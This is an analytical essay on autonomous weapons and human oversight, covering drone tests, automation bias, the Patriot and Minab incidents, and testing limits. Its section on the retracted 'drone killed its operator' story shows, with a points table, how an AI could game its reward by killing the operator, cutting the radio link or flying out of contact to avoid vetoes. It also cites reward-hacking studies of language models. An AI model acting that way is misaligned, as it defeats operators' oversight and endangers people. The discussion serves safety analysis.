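In January 2026 BAE Systems' small drone ALMA flew over a snow-covered test range in Sweden, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it with explosives. The Swedish company Scaleout supplied the software. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), published in September, reports that people set the parameters and pressed the start button, and that a standby pilot never had to intervene.

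This is prior authorisation, because people decided before the flight what the drone could do and where. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, notes that the drone relied on a "human-drawn map". "NATO-backed" probably refers to an accelerator programme for new defence technology that selected Scaleout in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025).

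People had drawn the boundary, but the software compared the objects inside it and made the final choice. The drone would therefore probably count as an autonomous weapon system under the American directive. The ranking also depends on the value someone assigned to each kind of object, as the route planner's scores do, and the published account does not identify who set those values.

The test provides little evidence about lost links, because the link worked throughout and the pilot could have stepped in. It provides even less about mistakes. A drone that picks the wrong vehicle on a closed range wastes a bomb, but the same mistake in a town could kill civilians. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen, a Dutch researcher on how people work with machines, warns of this gap between demonstrations in idealised conditions and real use, and argues that drones tested in peacetime may not be robust enough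 for war.

### How old the approval is

A person can also approve the attack shortly before the link is likely to fail. The American company Auterion demonstrated this on a Maryland farm, according to a Bloomberg account relayed in InternetUA's *Як виглядає рій дронів-убивць зблизька* (2026). An operator marked five points on the camera image of a Cold War tank and pressed one button. Five drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves, each towards its own point, and hit the tank with chalk charges.

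At an assumed 20 metres a second, those drones would take ten seconds to arrive. Little is likely to change in that time, and the operator has just looked at the target. If jamming starts 50 kilometres from the target, however, an aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour needs almost four minutes to cover the distance, and a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour needs 15. In that time, a vehicle can leave or a bus can arrive. Approval just before the final run therefore works well against short-range jamming, but it helps little when an aircraft loses contact much earlier.

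### When approval becomes nominal

Even with a perfect radio link, the operator may not consider each attack properly. If one operator supervises eight aircraft and each sends a request for approval every two minutes, four requests arrive every minute. An operator who takes 45 seconds to judge each request would need three minutes to judge those four.

If the operator works carefully, each aircraft gets an answer only once every six minutes, and some targets will have moved by then. To keep up, the operator would have to spend 15 seconds on each request and do nothing else, though a log would still record a human decision for every attack.

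Operators also cannot work at full capacity for long. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel on redirecting 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance fell significantly at 16, and the results suggested that people do markedly worse when busy more than about 70% of the time. At that limit, the eight aircraft need five operators instead of three, and one operator can handle fewer than two aircraft.

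Manufacturers advertise much higher numbers of drones per operator. Saab has software meant to let one soldier control up to 100 drones, according to heise online's *Military drone swarm technology from Saab*, but these are reconnaissance drones, so the soldier has no attacks to approve. In a live-fire test in Florida, one operator sent three Auterion drones against three separate targets, according to a company announcement carried by Defense and Munitions. This is some evidence that one person can direct several attacks at once, but the operator had little to judge because everyone at a test range knows what the targets are.

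An air force could also reduce the number of requests by having the software discard doubtful targets before a person sees them. That saves time, but the operator cannot spot targets it wrongly discards. Alternatively, the operator could approve a whole batch with one press. This works well when five drones are attacking one tank, but with eight targets in different places it amounts to prior authorisation, only given later.

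### Experiments on automation bias

Even with enough time, a person may accept a wrong suggestion because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information. This bias also leads people to miss problems that the aid has not flagged.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested 80 students on a simulated flying task. Some had only the instruments, which were always right. Others also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and it was usually right. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it gave a wrong recommendation, these students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

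Mosier and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, found similar errors among 25 airline pilots in a simulator, so inexperience alone may not explain the students' errors. When a false message reported an engine fire, the pilots shut down the engine although other instruments showed no fire. Some later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. Telling pilots that they were accountable for their performance made no significant difference, but those who felt accountable, whether or not they had been told they were, checked more and made fewer errors.

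In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied a task closer to the military one. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to trust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew more. Training may therefore help, although a short introduction could lead people to trust the algorithm too much. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the size of the effect may be different for trained crews.

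Good software can make the problem harder to notice. Suppose it is right 99 times in 100. In 50 minutes the operator of the eight aircraft would receive 200 requests, of which about two would be wrong. An operator who followed wrong advice as often as the students did would probably approve at least one of the two. Because nearly all the approved attacks would be correct, the operator would have no reason to suspect a problem.

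People also make serious errors without bad advice from a machine. Work cites an analysis of Afghanistan in which misidentified targets caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces, and people made most of those misidentifications. He also blames the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner, which killed 290 people, on overload among the commanders of the USS Vincennes, and thinks better automation might have prevented it. These cases are a good argument for giving operators software that helps them identify targets, but we still need to find out how often operators catch that software's mistakes.

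### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In the best-studied military example, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and threatened a third during the invasion of Iraq.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. Britain's Ministry of Defence (2004) found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The aircraft did not answer the coded radio query, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so its crew could not use information from the wider network. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising threats in general, not on spotting false alarms. They approved the launch, believing they were acting in self-defence.

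Shortly afterwards, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and hit it, hurting nobody. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

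A person approved the shot at the Tornado after too little checking, but it is unclear whether anyone approved the shot at the F/A-18. Better information might have saved the Tornado. To save the F/A-18's pilot, the crew needed to understand which mode the battery was in.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, gave part of the explanation in its report on the Patriot's performance. The system was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Three serious incidents amount to about one in 14,000 sorties, so a short peacetime trial would probably never reveal the problem.

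The board wanted crews to have more oversight of the system and a better view of the surrounding airspace. The operator of an unmanned aircraft would need both, but would have only the information received by radio.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war in 2026, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The article also cites Bloomberg's report that Maven, the American military's AI-enabled targeting system, had recommended the site.

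The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members, but had not released the results when The Jerusalem Post published *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The public therefore depends on leaks. Officials told Bloomberg that investigators had found flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, and the article's headline goes further than those findings, which list AI as one of several causes. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

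David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision. His opinion is informed and fits the way American forces normally approve such strikes, but it does not establish who approved this one or what that person saw. If he is right, human approval did not prevent the error. The missiles did not need to choose a target in flight, and jamming played no part in the error.

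Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) treats the Iran school strike as a failure that the military has a legal duty to learn from. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Schraagen's description of targeting illustrates the danger. The process may involve hundreds of people over several months, and whoever gives the final approval relies on their work. If that work includes an old image that shows no school, that person could study it for an hour and still approve the attack.

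The remedy is to check the target against another source, such as a recent photograph or someone who knows the town. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This may help if the software compares old records with new images, but it will probably repeat the mistake if it relies on the same outdated records.

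### Three standards for the human role

Governments and researchers have proposed several standards for how much a person must decide. An example illustrates the differences. Suppose an aircraft on its way to attack a mobile missile battery loses its radio link ten minutes before it arrives. By the time it arrives, the battery has moved two kilometres, just outside the area the commander authorised.

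Critics of autonomous weapons have used the phrase "meaningful human control" more than any other. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) proposed in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that the operator must make an informed, conscious decision, know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether the attack is lawful, and be trained on a properly tested weapon. Work notes that some advocates go further and want a person to be able to stop the weapon at any step. By that stricter standard, the aircraft must not attack after losing its link, even if the battery has not moved. Schraagen accepts a looser standard, arguing that people can have meaningful control because they choose the class of target and the area and switch the weapon on. The aircraft could then attack inside the area without a link, but could not attack a battery that had moved out of it.

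The American directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Work stresses that this does not oblige a person to approve each attack or even to watch it. The commander could exercise that judgement before take-off by studying the target and its surroundings and setting limits that the weapon can keep to. The directive also requires a weapon to finish within the time its commander intended, or else to stop or consult an operator again. An aircraft without a link cannot consult anyone, so it has to stop if the battery is outside the authorised area. The commander could have authorised a larger area before take-off, however, and the phrase "appropriate levels" gives little guidance on how large that area may be. The X-45A pilot's approval of a target in 2005 would satisfy both this standard and the strictest form of human control.

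*Meaningful Human Command* proposes a third standard. It argues that "control" assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who manages its every move. It would have officers command machines more as they command people, through mission command, which dates back to the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose, method and desired result, sets the constraints and acceptable risk, and lets subordinates use their initiative, but remains responsible throughout. For this mission, the order might be to keep the battery from firing for two hours without attacking anything within a kilometre of a village.

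Such an order helps when the link fails because it states the goal instead of listing movements that may no longer fit. The aircraft might determine that circling nearby is enough to keep the battery's radar off. But its software could also interpret the order as permission to follow the battery beyond the planned area, unless that area is one of the constraints. A lieutenant who is unsure can use common sense about what the commander would have wanted and is accountable for the choice, whereas software has only what its designers managed to build into it and cannot be held accountable.

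The proposal partly accounts for this. It rates several principles of mission command as both "yes" and "no" for machines, depending on the context, and it treats trust as dependent on competence at the particular task. Mission command also includes monitoring progress, which the commander cannot do while the link is down. An air force that adopted this standard would therefore still need a lost-link rule and test evidence that the aircraft interprets its orders as the commander meant them.

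## Wrong targets, wrong objectives and the limits of testing

An aircraft that has lost its communications link depends on its software to recognise the target and on its designers to have given it the right objective. Either the identification or the objective can be wrong. Because an air force usually installs the same software in many aircraft, one fault may appear in all of them at once. Testing reduces these risks, but showing that a failure is rare takes thousands of trials.

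### When half the flagged objects are wrong

Suppose an aircraft's sensors pick up 1,000 objects in a defended area, and 20 of them are missile radars. The classifier, the software that labels each object, identifies 95% of the missile radars but also mistakes 2% of the other objects for missile radars. It therefore flags 19 missile radars and about 20 other objects, so only about half of the objects it flags are missile radars.

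When targets are rare, a commander needs to know a classifier's precision, the share of flagged objects that are real targets, because overall accuracy can be misleading. This classifier labels about 979 of the 1,000 objects correctly, so the manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate, but software that never flagged anything would label 980 correctly.

Precision depends on the proportion of objects in the area that are radars, as well as on the software. If 200 of the 1,000 objects were missile radars, the same classifier would flag 190 of them and 16 other objects, so more than nine flags in ten would be right. If only five were, it would flag about five radars and 20 other objects. As the attacker destroys radars, each flag therefore becomes less likely to be right, even though the software is unchanged.

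Suppose engineers make the classifier stricter, so that it wrongly flags only 0.2% of other objects but also finds only 80% of the radars. It now flags 16 radars and two other objects, and it misses four radars that can still guide missiles at the next aircraft. Whether this is an improvement depends on the consequences of missing a radar and on what the two other objects are. The commander should make that judgement, although in practice an engineer may make it by choosing the setting.

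Checking each flagged object with a second sensor helps a great deal if the two sensors make unrelated mistakes. With the same error rates, a second check would leave 18 radars and, on average, less than half a wrong object. But mistakes are often related, and a good decoy may fool both sensors.

### Decoys and changed conditions

If the defender adds 20 decoys and the classifier flags 12 of them, the aircraft has 19 right targets and about 32 wrong ones.

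Conditions can also change without any deceit. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, gives the example of the Maven targeting system, whose image-recognition software was trained on pictures from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American staff tried to use it to track refugees there, but it was of little use until they added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. They could do this because Ukraine was a friendly country with many visible roads and vehicles. Before a war, an attacker may have few pictures of an enemy's hidden batteries to train on.

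After the attacker has gathered the training data, a defender who learns what the software looks for can also change how the batteries look or behave. If the classifier then finds 70% of 20 radars and wrongly flags 5% of 980 other objects, it gives 14 right targets and 49 wrong ones. It may report as much confidence as before, because its confidence estimates are still based on the old examples. ARI concludes that neither operators nor the software can be relied on to notice such failures as they happen.

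An enemy might also tamper with the training data so that the software learns to mislabel certain objects, or alter the objects themselves. Researchers have stuck pieces of tape to a stop sign and made image-recognition software read it as a speed limit sign. ARI takes this as a reason to keep people involved, since people can recognise tricks that fool software. No driver would misread the taped stop sign, but people are less likely to recognise a full-size decoy built to deceive them, and an operator who has got used to accepting the software's labels is less likely to notice when they are wrong.

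These dangers do not apply equally to all software. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out that a criticism of one kind of military AI may not carry over to another. Harpy compares signals with a stored list, so it has no training pictures to poison, though somebody could put the wrong signal on the list. Simple rules make a weapon's behaviour more predictable and therefore easier to test, but an enemy who can predict what it will do can plan around it.

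### The drone that "killed its operator"

Software can identify every target correctly and still do the wrong thing if its designers gave it a bad objective. The best-known example is a story about a mission against air defences, but its events did not happen.

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reprints the society's summary of his talk. Hamilton described a simulation in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites, and a human made the final decision on each attack. The drone got points for destroying a site, but the operator sometimes told it not to attack. Hamilton said it then killed the operator "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective".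 When the trainers took points away for killing the operator, he said, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

News outlets reported this as a real simulation. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* still has the original headline above the Air Force's denial. On 2 June the society added a correction in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". According to the correction, the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, and the Air Force had never tested an armed AI system in this way, real or simulated. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence for the original story, but could not check every simulation the service and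 its partners had run or find out who had devised the thought experiment.

Hamilton corrected his account but said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise that this was "a plausible outcome". Several experts gave their views in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn* (2023). Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, did not think it could have happened as described, and he expected the review required by the directive on autonomous weapons to catch any such design. Scharre was also sceptical, but said that software trained by trial and error does find loopholes in its scoring. His example was a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before it would have lost, which required no understanding of its trainers.

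The story also has a gap in its logic. If a human had to approve each attack, killing the operator would leave the drone with no further approvals and so no further points. The story makes sense only if the drone is allowed to attack unless the operator objects.

### The same story with numbers

Suppose the software gets 10 points for each site it destroys, but nothing for a site the operator has vetoed. If the operator doesn't respond, the strike is permitted. There are ten sites, and the operator would veto three of them, perhaps because people live nearby. The table gives the points for four ways of flying the mission, first under this scoring and then under two changes to the rules.

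| What the drone does | Original scoring | 50 points off for killing the operator | No attack without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the vetoes | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator, then attacks all ten | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Destroys the radio tower, then attacks all ten | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Flies where no radio signal reaches it, then attacks all ten | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Training adjusts the software towards whatever scores highest. Under the original scoring, every way of avoiding the veto earns 30 points more than obeying it, so the software can learn to avoid the veto without any hostility towards the operator. The behaviour in the last row is the most realistic, because it involves no violence and looks like ordinary flying. An aircraft may have good reasons to spend time behind hills, so testers might not notice that it does so most often when a veto is likely.

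The 50-point penalty removes the reason to kill the operator only on this mission. On a mission with 20 sites and six vetoes, obeying earns 140 points, while killing the operator earns 150 after the penalty. The designers could make the penalty enormous, but they would still have to think of the tower, the relay aircraft and the hills, and set a penalty for each.

Another remedy is to give the drone 10 points for every veto it obeys, so that it loses no points by obeying. But if only 80% of attacks succeed, an attempted attack earns 8 points on average, less than the 10 for an obeyed veto. The software then scores highest by proposing targets that the operator is sure to refuse. Designers could lower the reward for obeying to 8 points, but they would have to know the success rate, which changes with the target and the defences.

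The rule in the last column is better because the weapon cannot be released without approval, so the software cannot raise its score by cutting the link. The drawback is that jamming stops the attack, which is why some air forces want prior authorisation instead. The rule also gives the software a new way to raise its score. It can win approvals, for instance by showing the operator the camera angle in which a doubtful object looks most like a launcher.

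Designers could also have people rate whole missions and train the software to earn high ratings. Companies train many language models this way, usually with a second program that learns to imitate the human raters. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (below) describes how models learn to exploit flaws in that second program and earn high scores for poor answers.

As with forbidden targets in route planning, the most important rules are safest when kept separate from the score. The War Zone asked why the designers in the story had not blocked attacks on their own side. A separate lock on the weapon would prevent such attacks, but it would not stop the drone from flying behind a hill, because engineers can only lock out actions they have thought of.

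Whether the software would learn any of these loopholes in training depends on the simulator. If the simulated operator has no position on the map, the software cannot learn to attack that person, and Shanahan's view is probably right. But a realistic simulator for this mission has to include hills and radio reception, so the software could easily learn to avoid the veto by flying out of radio contact.

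A less dramatic mistake may be more likely than either. Suppose the designers want the software to destroy air defence sites, but the simulator counts a site as destroyed when its radar goes silent. Frightening the crew into switching the radar off only suppresses the site, but it would earn the software full points, and finishing the attack would add nothing to its score.

### Evidence that trained systems do this

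Recent evidence comes mostly from language models that use software tools, such as those that write and test computer code. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines reward hacking as getting a high score by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation, without doing the intended task. It compared the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero models on identical tasks. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and is rewarded for those that score well. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such research, V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%.

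*Reward Hacking Benchmark* calls this strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with more cheating, while *EvalSafetyGap* calls it suggestive and warns against pooling cheating rates across tests, because they depend heavily on the task and the tools the model can use. The more cautious reading seems right for a comparison within one family of models, though a difference of more than 20 times on identical tasks is unlikely to be chance.

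*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models on simple grid games that have a visible score and a hidden measure of safety. Without any training on the games, the models did well on the score and worse on safety. Some safe behaviour came from misunderstanding the game, so a good safety result did not always mean the model had followed the intended rule. The paper concludes that such failures are a structural result of giving capable models an imperfect measure to maximise.

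None of these tests involved an aircraft or a weapon, and a drone's flight software may be much narrower than a language model. The tests are good evidence for the general mechanism Hamilton described, but they don't measure how often it would occur in a combat aircraft. The risk probably grows if air forces replace narrow flight software with general models, whose training already covers what an operator and a radio tower are.

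### One fault in every aircraft

Suppose 100 aircraft each attack one target, and each has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong one. If their mistakes are independent, the force makes one wrong attack on average, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in a million. Now suppose instead that one software fault causes all the mistakes, and that certain conditions trigger it in one operation out of 100. The average is still one wrong attack per operation, but 99 operations have no wrong attacks, and in the other one all 100 aircraft attack wrong targets.

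A commander who looks only at the average cannot tell these two forces apart. The second is far more dangerous because 100 wrong attacks at once might destroy a friendly unit or start a wider war, while a single one may lead to an apology and an inquiry. The enemy also has more to gain from deceiving the second force, since a decoy that fools one aircraft will fool them all.

Human crews share faults as well. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the same software, and many pilots can receive the same wrong coordinates. But people differ in ways that copies of a program do not, so one pilot may question what another has accepted. Sharing information can remove even the small differences between autonomous aircraft. In the L3Harris trial, one aircraft's discovery changed the route of the aircraft behind it, and a false detection could presumably have done the same.

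An air force can install an update in a few aircraft first and wait for problems. It can also mix software from different suppliers, as the YFQ-44A's ability to run two programs would allow. Mixing software roughly doubles the testing, and it protects less than it seems to if both suppliers trained on the same pictures. It does not help if every aircraft loads the same out-of-date target list.

### What clean tests can prove

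Software that fails with probability p in each trial gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1−p)ⁿ. Testers do not know p, but they can calculate how large it could be before the chance of seeing no failures fell below a threshold they choose. For a threshold of 5%, they solve (1−p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of (1−p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

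With no failures in 3,000 trials, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. A single failure raises that limit to about 1.6 in a thousand, and testers would then need about 4,750 trials in all, with no second failure, to support the original claim.

Few robot tests come near these numbers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines run by AI, uses a slightly stricter version of the same method and calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials support a success rate of only 83.2%, so the failure rate could still be almost 17%. Even 64 clean flights, the number the X-45A programme had reached by its final exercise, would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 5%. Testers can sometimes stop early when the results are clear. *Physical AI* describes a method for comparing two programs that saves up to 32% of the trials, but a test that requires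 thousands would still need most of them.

A failure that occurs once in a thousand attacks would also happen repeatedly in a large war. American forces struck roughly 13,000 targets in Iran before the April ceasefire, so software with that failure rate would have made about 13 wrong attacks. The Patriot incidents of 2003 occurred about once in 14,000 sorties. The Army would have needed about 41,000 trials without a failure to show beforehand that the rate was lower than that.

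Telling two similar systems apart takes even more trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a test that should nearly always pass a system with a rate of 45% and nearly always reject one with a rate of 46%. The test would need about 22,942 trials, but the testers in the example had only 40.

#### Independent trials in realistic conditions

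The formula requires independent trials. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be related because they share equipment, operators or a continuous run. Suppose testers fly 30 situations 100 times each, and the software nearly always does the same thing when a situation repeats. The 3,000 flights then provide only about 30 independent results, which support a failure rate below 10%.

The trials must also resemble real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that one failed test proves little about a trained system, because testers can always find an input that makes it fail. The meaningful measure is the failure rate over cases that appear in the test as often as they will in service. Engineers can measure how often each case occurs for a factory robot, but they have to guess for a war that has not started, against an enemy who will adapt.

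Trials that match the real frequencies may also include very few of the worst cases. Suppose one radar in 500 stands next to a hospital. A realistic set of 3,000 trials would include about six such radars. If the software handles all six correctly, its failure rate beside hospitals could still be almost 40%. Testers therefore need a separate set with many more trials of the cases in which a mistake would be terrible, and they have to know which cases those are.

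*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* points out that no number of trials can rule out enemy interference that begins only after testing ends. A stricter statistical test costs more and still does not rule it out.

### Simulation and limits in flight

A simulator can fly 3,000 missions overnight at little cost, and nobody dies if the software fails. It can also reproduce situations too dangerous for any test range. But these missions measure only how often the software fails in the simulator. A million simulated missions without a failure would support a simulated failure rate of at most three in a million, and the real rate could still be one in ten if real radars behave differently from the simulated ones.

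Engineers can check for this by flying a smaller number of real missions and comparing the results with the simulator's predictions. They should also test the software in a simulator that a different team built, because software trained in one simulator may have learned its quirks. The Pentagon's AI strategy for 2026 includes a project to speed up simulation and feed operational experience back into it. This would help if units report their failures honestly.

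Fixed rules can also limit what trained software does in flight. A separate, simple program can block weapon release outside an approved area, after a set time or without a valid approval. Testers can read this program's rules, and they do not need thousands of trials to show that the trained software will keep its weapon releases within those limits, because it cannot override the block.

If the trained software errs once in 100 attacks and the safety program misses one error in 100, wrong attacks should occur once in 10,000 attacks, provided the two fail for unrelated reasons. If both use the same satellite position and it is wrong by 500 metres, the trained software will attack the wrong place and the safety program will approve it. Simple limits also work only for things that are simple to measure. A program can check a position against a boundary on a map, but checking whether a building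 is a school takes the same kind of recognition that may have failed in the trained software.

### Updates and certification

Retraining can change a program's behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the update. Strictly, the 3,000 clean trials then apply only to the old version. An air force that updates its software every month and wants the same assurance each time would need 36,000 trials a year. It can avoid some of these by rerunning old tests in simulation and reserving flights for what has changed, but it is hard to know what has changed in trained software without testing all of it. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, conclude that "test now, deploy forever" is obsolete for generative models such as those the Pentagon now uses in targeting.

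*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes certifying military AI by "justified confidence", meaning evidence that the system will work reliably and within acceptable risk. The older technological readiness scale mainly measures whether a prototype worked in a demonstration. Under the new standard, a 5% error rate might be acceptable for software that makes recommendations but unacceptable for software that controls a weapon. The paper concedes that the testing this requires takes a lot of time and money.

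ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a document listing its training data and the gaps in that data, the conditions in which testers had validated it, its known failures and the uses for which it should not be fielded. The last item is the most useful, because a commander could see from it that software tested in a desert is not certified for a city. But the document would be out of date after the first software update, so each new version would need its own. The list of known failures would also help an enemy, so it would probably have to stay secret.

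ARI would add a legal minimum of five seconds for a person to consider an autonomous attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. It bases this partly on research on drivers of automated cars. Five seconds may be enough to notice that something is badly wrong, but the operator of eight aircraft had three times as long for each request and was still overloaded.

### Faster fielding in 2026

These proposals would increase testing, but the Pentagon has been trying to field AI faster. The Department of War's January strategy (2026), signed by Hegseth, lists test, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. It sets up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law, and it directs staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The newest commercial models are to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, so a team would have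 to run 100 independent trials a day to complete 3,000 in that time.

The 30-day rule covers general models of the kind used in command posts, so it does not set a deadline for a drone's flight software. The attitude to testing extends beyond those models. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that barriers in testing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks". *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, objects that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into something officials can negotiate away.

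There is a serious case for speed, because troops waiting for a perfect weapon must fight with an older one, and an enemy's jamming may change faster than a test programme can finish. The strategy calls for putting AI in operators' hands and gathering feedback "within days not years". Real operations also provide the representative conditions that test ranges lack. But failures in operations can kill people, and a force learns from them only if somebody investigates and records them.

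The Pentagon's independent testing office, which is best placed to do that, has shrunk. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over weapons that included the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025. After Hegseth ordered cuts, it had 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Its air warfare group went from 14 posts to four and then six. The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year.

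Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes, some in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also feared that the armed services could use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such fast-track efforts in February. The warnings come from people whose own office lost posts, but who would also know what is no longer being checked. GAO does not trace any accident to the cuts.

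In a June letter, Senator Gallego also feared that rushing to revise the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days would shorten testing and lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He argued that an enemy might even cause such an accident deliberately, so that the country where it happened would stop American forces from using its bases.

Kane and Chaudhry are less opposed to the new policy. They think many of the old barriers should have been removed, but that the Pentagon lacks the staff and facilities to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. They add that hurried evaluation can be self-defeating, because operators stop using software after it fails in ways they weren't warned about.

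Outsiders now have less information to judge from. By 31 July the testing office had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded the reports' return, as Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. In her letter, Warren quotes the Pentagon's estimate that cuts to the office will save more than $300 million a year and asks for the analysis behind it.

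## Law, responsibility and the moral case for and against delegation

A commander can use a well-tested weapon unlawfully, because whether an attack is lawful depends on its circumstances as well as on the weapon. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, has almost no rules written specifically for autonomous weapons, so the general rules on attacks apply. Most of these general rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the treaty, but many of its rules bind them as customary law.

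The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that a person has to judge whether each attack is lawful and cannot leave that judgement to a machine. With an autonomous weapon, the commander does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that, before launch, the commander has to consider every strike the weapon might make while it is active and any reasonably foreseeable change on the ground. This follows from its view that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this. If the attack began only when the software picked a target, there might be nobody in a position to judge whether it was lawful.

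### Distinction

Commanders may attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A missile-guidance radar contributes to military action by its nature, as a tank or a warship does, and that will not change while the weapon is in the air. The military advantage of destroying it can change, for instance if friendly troops have captured the radar since launch. Even so, a commander can normally satisfy this rule before launch for a military radar if the search is short and the commander knows whose radars are in the area.

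The requirement to attack only military objectives is harder to satisfy for a radar that serves both airliners and the air defence network. Such a radar is a military objective only while the armed forces use it. If they stop taking its data at noon, destroying it at 11:50 might be lawful, depending on the danger to airliners, but destroying it at 12:10 would be an attack on a civilian object. The radar's signal is identical at both times, so somebody needs to find out shortly before the attack whether the armed forces are still using it.

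The commander also has to know what besides the intended target could trigger a strike. The ICRC considers activating an autonomous weapon without that knowledge an indiscriminate attack. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 19 missile radars and about 20 other objects. The commander might launch lawfully if testers had established that the other objects would be decoys and army trucks, but if nobody knew what they would be, the launch itself would break the law on the ICRC's reading.

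### Proportionality

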